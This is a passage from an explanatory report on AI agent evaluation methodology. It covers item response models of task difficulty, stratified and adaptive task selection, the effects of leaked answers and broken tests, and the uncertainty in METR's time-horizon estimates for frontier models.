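In a further test with slightly higher correlations, the formula correctly identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time, or 60% if the benchmark was new. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, while running an agent ten times on each task takes roughly 100 million. This makes the prediction useful for choosing which drafts to test first, but it can't replace the runs.

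Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, assembled results from 30 benchmarks and predicted the difficulty of 9,299 tasks from embeddings alone. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with fitted difficulty, but a baseline that gave each task its benchmark's average reached 0.47. Within benchmarks, the predictions' correlation was 0.30. Most of the apparent success therefore came from knowing which benchmark a task belonged to, which the task's designer always knows.

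### Does difficulty for agents match human time?

A difficulty of 1.7 means little to anyone outside the evaluation. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, convert such numbers into human working time. They fitted a two-parameter model to agents' results on several benchmarks at once, then used 170 METR tasks with known human times to fit a straight line:

$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

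Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about five hours. The line accounted for 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time.

That figure shows how well the line fits the tasks used to draw it, and the enormous range of those tasks, from single computer actions to research projects, makes the fit look better. A better test is a benchmark whose human times were not used in the calibration. On SWE-bench Verified, where people had sorted tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, BRIDGE's median estimate rose from each band to the next. BRIDGE's estimates also matched the bands better than estimates based on failure rates or on a language model's reading of the task.

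On Cybench, a set of security challenges, R² fell to 0.45, although 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. Krsteski and colleagues list only 15 Cybench tasks with results, which they took from BRIDGE, so 92.3% is probably 12 of 13 tasks. Liu, Gala and colleagues also left out every Cybench task that no model solved. This sensibly avoids the problem of infinite difficulties, but it removes the hardest tasks, for which an estimate of human time would be most useful.

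Other researchers have since examined the link:

- Krsteski and colleagues repeated the calibration on 158 tasks and got a factor of 2.23. The data overlap with BRIDGE's, so this checks the calculation rather than the idea.
- Krsteski and Meyer used 1,676 tasks with human times. The rank correlation between difficulty and time was only 0.42. On benchmarks left out of the calibration it averaged 0.46, with large differences from one benchmark to another.
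- Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the shape of the curve, using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The relationship was close to a straight line for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller step for an AI system than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply human time by ten.

These results are consistent if human time predicts difficulty well when comparing very short tasks with very long ones, but much less well when comparing tasks of similar length. BRIDGE's conversion can therefore give a rough estimate of the human time a whole benchmark represents, but its estimate for a single task could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

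### Leaks, broken tests and strict grading

A task's fitted difficulty reflects everything that makes agents pass or fail, including leaked answers and faulty tests. Suppose a task has a true difficulty of 2, so agents with ability 0 solve it 12% of the time. If half of them have memorized the answer, the pass rate rises to 56% and the fitted difficulty falls to −0.2. A test that rejects correct solutions has the opposite effect. Suppose another task has a true difficulty of −2.2, so agents with ability 0 solve it 90% of the time. If its test rejects four out of five correct solutions, the pass rate falls to 18% and the fitted difficulty rises to 1.5.

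Grading rules can have an even larger effect. On HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work in the data that Krsteski and colleagues assembled, a run succeeds only if it passes every one of dozens of checks. Only 0.2% of runs succeeded, although the average run passed 29% of its checks. A more lenient rule would make the same work look far easier.

Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for such problems by subtracting predicted difficulty from fitted difficulty. A task that is much harder than predicted from its text may have a broken test, and one that is much easier may have leaked. They illustrate this with two Django tasks from OpenAI's audit. The task whose tests require the `edit_only` option, which its description doesn't mention, was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The task about a login with no username, whose fix GPT-5.2 had reproduced, was 0.56 standard deviations easier.

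Both signs are as expected, but the example is weak evidence for the method. The formula predicted the same difficulty for both tasks, 0.05, which is almost exactly average, so subtracting it added nothing to the pass rates of 9% and 72%. Testing the idea properly would require many tasks that experts had audited without knowing the predictions.

### When one scale is not enough

The Rasch model assumes that if one task is harder than another for one agent, it is harder for every agent. But agents have different strengths. On *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Some of this difference is luck, since each agent had only four attempts per task.

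Luck could also explain much of the variation between subjects. The leading agent changes across the benchmark's ten classes of security weakness, but each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. With 25 tasks, an agent's success rate has a standard error of about 8 points, and the top four agents are within 3 points of one another overall. The lead would often change between classes even if all four had identical strengths. Luck could similarly explain why Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie overall on *CRM-Agent-Bench* but rank second and ninth on the hard tasks, where they differ by 7 tasks out of 148.

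Larger collections give better evidence. Krsteski and colleagues estimated the abilities of 55 models separately for five kinds of work, including programming, office work and web browsing, then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the combined score that accounts for the most variation between models. That score accounted for 55% of the variation, and it took three scores to account for 80%. When they compared individual benchmarks instead, the first score accounted for only 25% to 34%. Those shares are probably too low, because the team filled gaps in the data with averages, which weakens the relationship between benchmarks. Still, they suggest that general ability is real but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

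An agent's ability also depends on both its model and its scaffold. Ge and colleagues gave each its own ability score and added the two, so they can predict results for untested combinations. Bulut checked this on SWE-bench Verified, using the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. Models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. Adding the two scores is therefore a good approximation, but it can be badly wrong for individual agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

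An evaluator who suspects that one scale obscures such differences can fit the model separately for each kind of task and compare the agents' abilities. Each kind needs enough tasks, or the separate scales will mostly reflect chance, as they probably would for the ten classes in *CWE-bench*.

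## How should difficulty shape the choice of tasks and the reporting of results?

Once evaluators have an estimate of each task's difficulty, they can decide how many easy and hard tasks a benchmark contains. If they draw tasks at random instead, the mix varies by chance. In the first section, an unlucky draw lowered the invented agent's true success rate from 58% to 54.8%.

*Stratified sampling* removes this source of error. The evaluator divides the wider class of tasks into groups, called *strata*, and draws a fixed number at random from each. Here the strata are bands of similar difficulty. Let $W_h$ be band *h*'s share of the wider class, $n_h$ the number of tasks drawn from it and $s_h$ the agent's success rate on them. With one run per task, the estimated success rate and its variance are

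$$\hat s = \sum_h W_h\, s_h, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat s) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{s_h(1-s_h)}{n_h}$$

If the evaluator always draws 40 easy, 40 medium and 20 hard tasks, the invented agent's standard error is 3.9 points instead of 4.9. Reaching 3.9 points with purely random draws would take 158 tasks.

The example is a best case for bands. All the tasks in a band are equally hard for the agent, so the bands capture all the task variance. If they captured only half of it, the standard error would be 4.5 points. If the agent succeeded equally often in every band, there would be no gain, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) points out. Bands help more when each task is run several times, because they reduce task variance, which repeated runs do not. With five runs per task, bands that capture half the task variance cut the standard error from 3.5 to 2.7 points.

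The evaluator can sample some bands more heavily than their share of tasks. *Neyman allocation*, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes, minimises the variance for a given number of tasks by making $n_h$ proportional to $W_h$ times the standard deviation of outcomes within the band. That standard deviation is 0.5 for the medium tasks and 0.3 for the others, so the best split is about 32 easy, 53 medium and 16 hard tasks. The standard error falls only from 3.9 to 3.8 points.

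Such a small gain is hardly worth the risk, because the evaluator must guess the standard deviations before testing the agent. In a pilot test of five easy tasks, the invented agent would pass all five 59% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign no more easy tasks. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compared Neyman and proportional allocation on image classifiers. Neyman allocation brought large improvements on some datasets, but on others it did worse than proportional allocation and sometimes worse than the baseline. *TS-Neyman* reduces the risk by keeping a range of plausible variances for each band and updating it after every result, so it keeps testing bands whose variance is still uncertain.

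### Where do the weights come from?

The weights $W_h$ should reflect the mix of difficulty in the work the score is about. A company that wants an agent to fix software faults could take last year's fault reports, have engineers rate the difficulty of a random sample, and use the resulting proportions as weights. The benchmark can have a different mix, because the formula reweights the results.

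Without a stated use, a total score has no clear meaning. Suppose a second agent solves 80% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. Which agent is better depends on the weights:

| Easy / medium / hard | Invented agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 58% | 57% |
| One third each | 50% | 52% |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 42% | 46% |

An ordinary benchmark average also uses weights. They are simply the shares of easy and hard tasks that its builders happened to include.

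*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* measures how far such a mix is from a chosen target. It places every task on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculates the average distance the tasks would have to move to match the target. If one agent's lead over another changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty, the benchmark's mix can misstate the lead by at most *L* times this distance. For example, if the lead grows steadily from zero on the easiest tasks to 50 points on the hardest, a mix at a distance of 0.16 from the target can misstate the lead by up to 8 points.

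When nobody knows which mix of difficulty a benchmark should aim for, the paper recommends an even spread. Suppose one agent leads another by a known average amount across the difficulty scale, but the lead could be concentrated anywhere on it. Uneven weights might fall mostly where the lead is small, and only even weights are certain to give the average lead. But this argument depends on the scale. The paper sets the easiest task in a benchmark to 0 and the hardest to 1, so adding one extremely hard task would shift the others and change which mix counts as even. An even spread is a reasonable default for a general-purpose benchmark, but a company that knows its own mix of work should use that instead.

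### Gaps in the difficulty of 25 benchmarks

The paper applied this measure to 25 benchmarks, using item response models to estimate task difficulty. For the 21 benchmarks that don't involve agents, it ran 12 language models of widely different ability. For the four agent benchmarks, it used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, including HumanEval at 0.148. All four agent benchmarks were closer, ranging from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard to 0.084 for GAIA.

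The paper also reports gaps, which are stretches of the scale with no tasks. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, including two of the agent benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard (0.113) and a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified (0.149). Gaps occur partly because benchmarks are small. If 50 tasks fell at random along the scale, the largest gap would typically be about 0.09, and with CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks it would be about 0.10. HumanEval's gap of 0.165 is more surprising, because it has 164 problems.

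The paper proves that if an agent improved only on tasks whose difficulty falls inside a gap, no test on the benchmark could reliably detect the improvement, however many runs the evaluator made. This is a worst case, and the Rasch model that the paper used to estimate difficulty rules it out, because in that model a rise in ability improves an agent's chances on every task. Real agents don't follow the model exactly, so a gap could hide part of an improvement, but it is unlikely to hide a large one completely.

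The paper introduces BenchFill to fill the gaps. A language model rewrites existing tasks of similar difficulty, and the reference models attempt each new version to measure its difficulty on the same scale. BenchFill repeats this for up to eight rounds and picks the version closest to the middle of the gap. A person then reviews that version. Adding three tasks to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of their three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

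None of the eight was an agent benchmark, and the method would be expensive for agent benchmarks. Filling one gap can take 128 candidate tasks, so even if each of 12 agents ran each candidate only once, adding one task would take about 1,500 runs.

### Reporting each difficulty band

Separate results for each difficulty band let readers apply their own weights. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports results this way for 107 planning problems, such as scheduling staff or routing vehicles. An agent passes if its plan breaks no rules and is good enough compared with a reference solution. The team assigned the bands while building the tasks by rating six features, such as how strongly the constraints interact and how much data the task involves. The ratings therefore don't depend on which agents later failed.

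| Model | Easy (32 tasks) | Medium (41) | Hard (34) | All (107) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 39% | 21% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 39% | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31% | 44% | 21% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 29% | 15% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

Sonnet 4.6 passed almost twice as many tasks overall as MiniMax-M2.7, but on the easy tasks MiniMax passed 13 and Sonnet 10. A company with only easy planning problems would have no reason to prefer Sonnet based on these results, but it could not tell that from the totals alone.

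Differences within a band are often due to chance, though. GPT-5.4 passed 7 of the 34 hard tasks (Wilson interval 10% to 37%) and Opus 4.6 passed 5 (6% to 30%). GPT-5.3-Codex's better result on medium tasks than on easy ones could also be luck.

Thirteen of the 14 agents in the study made one full run, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made three. The largest standard deviation across its runs was 6.5 points, for the success rate on easy tasks. Li and colleagues call such figures "descriptive estimates" and decline to turn them into confidence intervals. This caution is justified because, with only three normally distributed values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The spread across runs also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

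The task-level results allow a better estimate of both standard errors. Of the 32 easy tasks, DeepSeek passed 7 in all three runs, 11 in one or two, and 14 in none. By the formulas for repeated runs, its average success rate of 39.6% has a standard error of 3.5 points for these exact tasks and 7.2 points for similar ones.

The bands also differ in consistency. DeepSeek passed 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one in all three runs.

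An evaluator who plans to report results by difficulty band should include enough tasks in each band to estimate its success rate usefully. In the invented benchmark, the success rate on the 20 hard tasks has a standard error of 6.7 points. Drawing 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard tasks would reduce that to 5.1 points and would raise the standard error of the weighted total only from 3.9 to 4.2 points.

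### Why half-solved tasks are the most informative

Some evaluators only want to rank agents, and they can save money by leaving out tasks that almost every agent passes or fails. Item response theory measures how much one run at a task contributes to an estimate of an agent's ability by its *Fisher information*. This is the square of the rate at which the success probability rises with ability, divided by the variance of the outcome. In the Rasch model, both the rate and the variance equal p(1 − p), so

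$$I = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

A task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has a 50% chance of success. The outcome is most unpredictable at that point, but a small change in ability also changes the chance of success the most, and this second effect is stronger. The information per task is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. In the invented benchmark, 62 medium tasks would therefore measure the agent's ability as precisely as all 100 tasks.

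An *adaptive test* applies this to each agent separately. It starts with a task of medium difficulty and re-estimates the agent's ability after every result. It then picks the remaining task that gives the most information at the new estimate, which is usually harder after a pass and easier after a failure. Testing stops when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

An adaptive test steers every agent towards tasks it passes about half the time, so an agent's raw score on those tasks is not its success rate on the full benchmark. To estimate that rate, the evaluator has to use the item response model to predict the agent's results on the tasks it wasn't given.

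A simpler method gives every agent the same reduced set of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps the tasks that earlier agents passed in 30% to 70% of attempts. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, rankings from the reduced sets still had an average correlation of 0.93 with rankings from the full benchmarks. Using only the hardest tasks gave much worse rankings, because most agents failed nearly all of them.

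These correlations make the method look somewhat better than it is. The full score includes the runs used for the reduced score, so an agent that gets lucky on the selected tasks moves up in both rankings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Ndzomga had results from 101 agents with five runs per task, random sets of tasks of the same size did just as well on average. The filter helped most on benchmarks with fewer agents and only one run per task. The filter didn't work on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only 4 of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

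### Predicting a full score from a few tasks

Predicting an agent's success rate is harder than ranking it. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* tried to predict success rates on four versions of SWE-bench using 10% of the tasks. It sorts tasks into bands by earlier agents' success rates, then selects a proportional number from each band, choosing the most informative ones. It estimates how informative a task is from whether earlier agents passed it and from summaries of how they worked on it.

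The predicted success rates were wrong by 4.1 points on average, while seven earlier item-response methods were wrong by 13 to 29 points. Those methods are a weak comparison, because an evaluator who ran the agent on a random 10% of the tasks and reported the share it passed would be wrong by at most about 5 points on average. On the largest version, with 2,294 tasks, random sampling would be wrong by at most 2.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the new method. The new method's advantage is on the smaller benchmarks. With 30 of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks, its error was 4.5 points, while a random sample's could be as high as 6.9.

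Choosing the most informative tasks overall, regardless of band, raised the average error from 4.1 to 17.6 points, although the rankings remained fairly accurate. The selected tasks were too hard and too similar to represent the whole benchmark.

Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, went further and used as few as one task. A language model summarises how the new agent approached the task, for example how it found the relevant code and whether it tested its fix. Software compares this summary with those of earlier agents and predicts a similar score to theirs. The best predictions combined this method with an item response model. To imitate the arrival of a new model, the researchers left out all earlier agents from the same model family. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

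| Method | SWE-bench Verified: 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share passed, random tasks | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Item response model, random tasks | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Item response model, adaptive tasks | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Combined method, adaptive tasks | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

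At an assumed $2 per run, the combined method reached an error below 10 points on SWE-bench Verified with one random task, for $2. Reaching that level cost $10 with the item response model alone and $40 with the share of tasks passed. These figures exclude the cost of the summaries and the original runs by 107 earlier agents.

Much of the accuracy in the one-task result comes from the earlier agents' scores. Predicting that each new agent would match their average, without running it, gave an error of 13.9 points. With 20 adaptive tasks, the summaries no longer improved the predictions on SWE-bench Verified. The remaining error of 3.4 points is small enough to justify dropping a weak agent early, but far too large to separate neighbours at the top of the leaderboard.

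The experiment also confirms that raw scores from adaptive tests are misleading. With 20 adaptively chosen tasks on Terminal-Bench, the raw pass rate was off by an average of 13.2 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for randomly chosen tasks.

### How selection can bias a result

Evaluators can create false differences between difficulty bands by using the same runs to define the bands and to score the agent. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing every task and attempts each one three times. The evaluator labels a task hard if the agent passed it at most once, and easy otherwise. In those runs, the agent's success rate will be about 25% on "hard" tasks and 75% on "easy" ones, although all the tasks are equally difficult. In new runs, it would be about 50% on both. Evaluators can avoid this by defining the bands from ratings or from other agents' results. Ndzomga did so by leaving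 out each tested agent's results when selecting tasks.

A similar bias arises when benchmark builders keep only the tasks that a particular model failed. In one full run, the invented agent would fail about 42 of the 100 tasks. On a second attempt at those 42, it would pass about 37%, partly because some of its failures were bad luck. Another agent with the same 58% success rate but unrelated strengths would still pass about 58% of them. The new benchmark would show a 21-point gap between two equally good agents. Selecting tasks with several models from different developers reduces this bias, but it still favours any agent whose weaknesses differ from those of the models used.

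Predictions from reduced sets can also be wrong for a new kind of agent, because they rely on it finding the same tasks hard as earlier agents did. In the invented benchmark, suppose a new scaffold raises the success rate on hard tasks from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else. The true success rate rises from 58% to 66%, but a reduced set of medium tasks would show no improvement. Ndzomga found signs of this problem in real data. Predictions from the best selection methods accounted for 90% of the variation in scores when a single agent was left out, but only 65% when all agents with the same scaffold were left out.

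Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can also change which model looks best. They estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their central estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. Adding tasks of the same kind did little to make the rankings more reliable, but spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These projections are uncertain because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, but they suggest that an evaluator ranking models should use the resources saved by a reduced task set to test other scaffolds and other kinds of work.

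Some of the savings should also go toward checking the reduced set. Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark and selecting new tasks if the rankings no longer match. A smaller check is to give each new agent a random sample of the omitted tasks and compare its results with the predictions. In the example, 20 hard tasks would be enough to reveal the new scaffold's improvement, since the agent would pass about 10 of them instead of the predicted 2.

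## How does success change with the length of a task, and how precisely is this known?

When results are grouped into easy, medium and hard tasks, readers still can't tell how difficult each group is. METR instead relates success to the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the horizons of leading models and the shorter task length at which each has an 80% chance. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the agent's, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

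### From timed tasks to a curve

METR calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. *Time skilled people.* Contractors with about five years' experience on average do each task as fast as they can. METR averages the successful times or, failing that, uses an estimate.
2. *Run the agent.* The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and software grades each run as a pass or a failure.
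3. *Fit a curve.* Software finds the curve that best predicts the agent's success from the logarithm of human time.
4. *Read off the horizons.* The curve crosses 50% at one task length and 80% at a shorter one.

For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives a success probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with human time in place of a fitted difficulty. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success probability:

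$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{0.8} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the easy tasks in the invented 100-task benchmark take a person 10 minutes, the medium ones 2 hours and the hard ones 24 hours, and the agent succeeds on 90%, 50% and 10% of them. A curve with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.88 passes through all three points and crosses 80% at 25 minutes. With 20 easy and 40 hard tasks, the agent's success rate would fall from 58% to 42%, but its horizon would still be 2 hours, because the curve depends on how often the agent succeeds at each length, not on how many tasks of each length there are.

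METR's tasks come in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, so a large family could dominate the fit. As METR explained in a March 2026 analysis of its method, the software chooses *h* and β to maximise

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\left[\hat s_i \ln p_i + (1-\hat s_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

where ŝᵢ is the share of runs that passed at task *i* and nᵢ is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a single unrelated task. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally.

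### An interval from two hours to twenty

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the 95% interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the estimate is imprecise.

METR calculates these intervals with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families at random, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The later stages partly double-count variation already included in the first, as in the two-stage bootstrap that Indeed tested, so the intervals are probably a little too wide for the sources of random variation they cover.

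But these confidence intervals leave out other errors. Every refit treats the human times as exact and assumes that success follows a logistic curve. Resampling a set of software tasks also can't show how an agent would do at other kinds of work.

The upper end of the interval was so high because only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. Estimating where an agent's success rate falls below 50% requires it to fail some long tasks. If a bootstrap sample contains few of those failures, the curve may not cross 50% until well beyond five hours.

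METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper end was now about 4 times the lower end, down from more than 11 times, and the interval shrank by 40% on a logarithmic scale. Adding a third more tasks of the same mix would normally shrink it by about 14%, so most of the narrowing probably came from the new long tasks.

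The narrower interval comes from a bootstrap that ignores errors in estimated human task times, and a larger share of the long tasks now relies on such estimates. METR had measured human times for 6 of the original 14 long tasks but for only 5 of the 31 in the new set.

The new tasks also shifted other models' horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most new estimates lay within the old intervals, but the one for this GPT-4 version was just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. Random variation between runs and a change in the software that runs the tests caused some of these shifts.

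### How much do the assumptions matter?

By February 2026, the new set was also too easy to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. With so few clear failures, the data barely limit how long the horizon could be.

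In a March analysis, METR examined how much such estimates depend on choices in the calculation. The analysis followed the discovery that a mistaken penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Using other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
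| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Smaller |
| Correcting for random error in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models | Perhaps 20% higher |
| Dropping the family weights | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The shape of the curve matters because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these, so the fitting method penalises each failure heavily. A failure adds 0.7 to the penalty if the predicted success probability was 50%, but 6.9 if it was 99.9%. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter task length and, for the strongest models, 50% at a longer one. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell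 from 12 to 9 hours, even though the change improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Giving all models the same slope worked best. Nguyen and Fithian used that version as their baseline and improved on it by estimating the curve's shape from the data. The gains were largest for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original intervals.

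The 40% drop on private tasks, a change of almost five hours, came almost entirely from leaving out a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. Leakage is a possible cause, since about 15% of METR's tasks are public. However, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning ones. Another possible cause is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind.

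Human times are a less visible source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

METR estimated the effect with a method called SIMEX, which involves adding more random error to the human times, observing how the horizons change, and extrapolating the trend back to zero error. This correction reduced the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is rough, because METR could not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60% for the leading models.

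Combining this correction with private tasks gave 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the published interval. METR concluded that reasonable choices generally give estimates within the intervals, and that the selection of tasks, which often doubles or halves a horizon, matters more than the choice of model. But nearly all the alternatives lowered the 50% figure, so the top of Opus 4.6's interval is less plausible than the bottom.

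METR's human times leave out people's failed attempts, which has the opposite effect on its time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Why trends are steadier than single horizons

If METR's human times were all double their true values, every horizon would also be doubled, but the ratios between models would be correct. Suppose two models released a year apart have measured horizons of 1 hour and 8 hours. That is three doublings, or one every four months. Halving both horizons to correct this gives 30 minutes and 4 hours, which is still three doublings.

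ErnestScribbler's results fit this reasoning. Including random error in the human times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A shared error as large as the typical difference between people moved all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Errors in task times don't cancel out of the doubling time if they vary with task length. If only the long tasks' times were double what they should be, the corrected horizons in the example would be 1 hour and 4 hours, and the doubling time would be six months instead of four. The opposite could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

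Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 days on Time Horizon 1.1, mainly because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Testing two models on the same tasks makes the comparison between their horizons more precise, as it does for success rates. GPT-5's interval on Time Horizon 1.1, from 117 to 480 minutes, overlaps heavily with Opus 4.5's, from 170 to 729 minutes. If the two estimates were independent, Opus 4.5's horizon could be from about half to four times GPT-5's. If the errors in the logarithms of the estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the range would narrow to about 0.95 to 2.4 times.

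METR resamples separately for each model, so its published intervals don't show this benefit. An evaluator comparing two models should draw the same families and tasks for both in every bootstrap sample and calculate the ratio of their horizons each time.

### Can an agent really do 80% of hour-long tasks?

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore describes a mixture of tasks the agent usually completes and tasks it usually fails, more than an even chance at each one. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs at one task ended all in success or all in failure, compared with about 60% expected if length alone determined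 an agent's chances.

When tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty, the success curve is flatter, which makes the 80% horizon shorter for a given 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.6. If difficulty varied so much more in real work that the slope was 0.3, the 80% horizon would fall to about 7 minutes with the same 50% horizon.

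Critics argue that something like this happens outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The extrapolation gave the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (an implied 12 minutes or so) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam matched the models more closely, the extrapolated figures were still 33 and 41 times the horizons in the companies' data.

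These ratios are weaker evidence against METR's measurements than they seem, because Naam didn't use a measured METR horizon. The 26.7 hours came from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon of an agent with Opus 4.6's curve would then fall from about 70 minutes to 7.

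METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks differ from real work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR's human completion times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who already knows the code. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

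METR's evidence suggests that the 80% horizon for its own tasks is more likely to be too low than too high, because fitting other curves and correcting for error in human times mostly raise it. An agent may still pass 80% of hour-long tasks in METR's set but a much smaller share of hour-long jobs in a company. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

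### Twenty-seven hours

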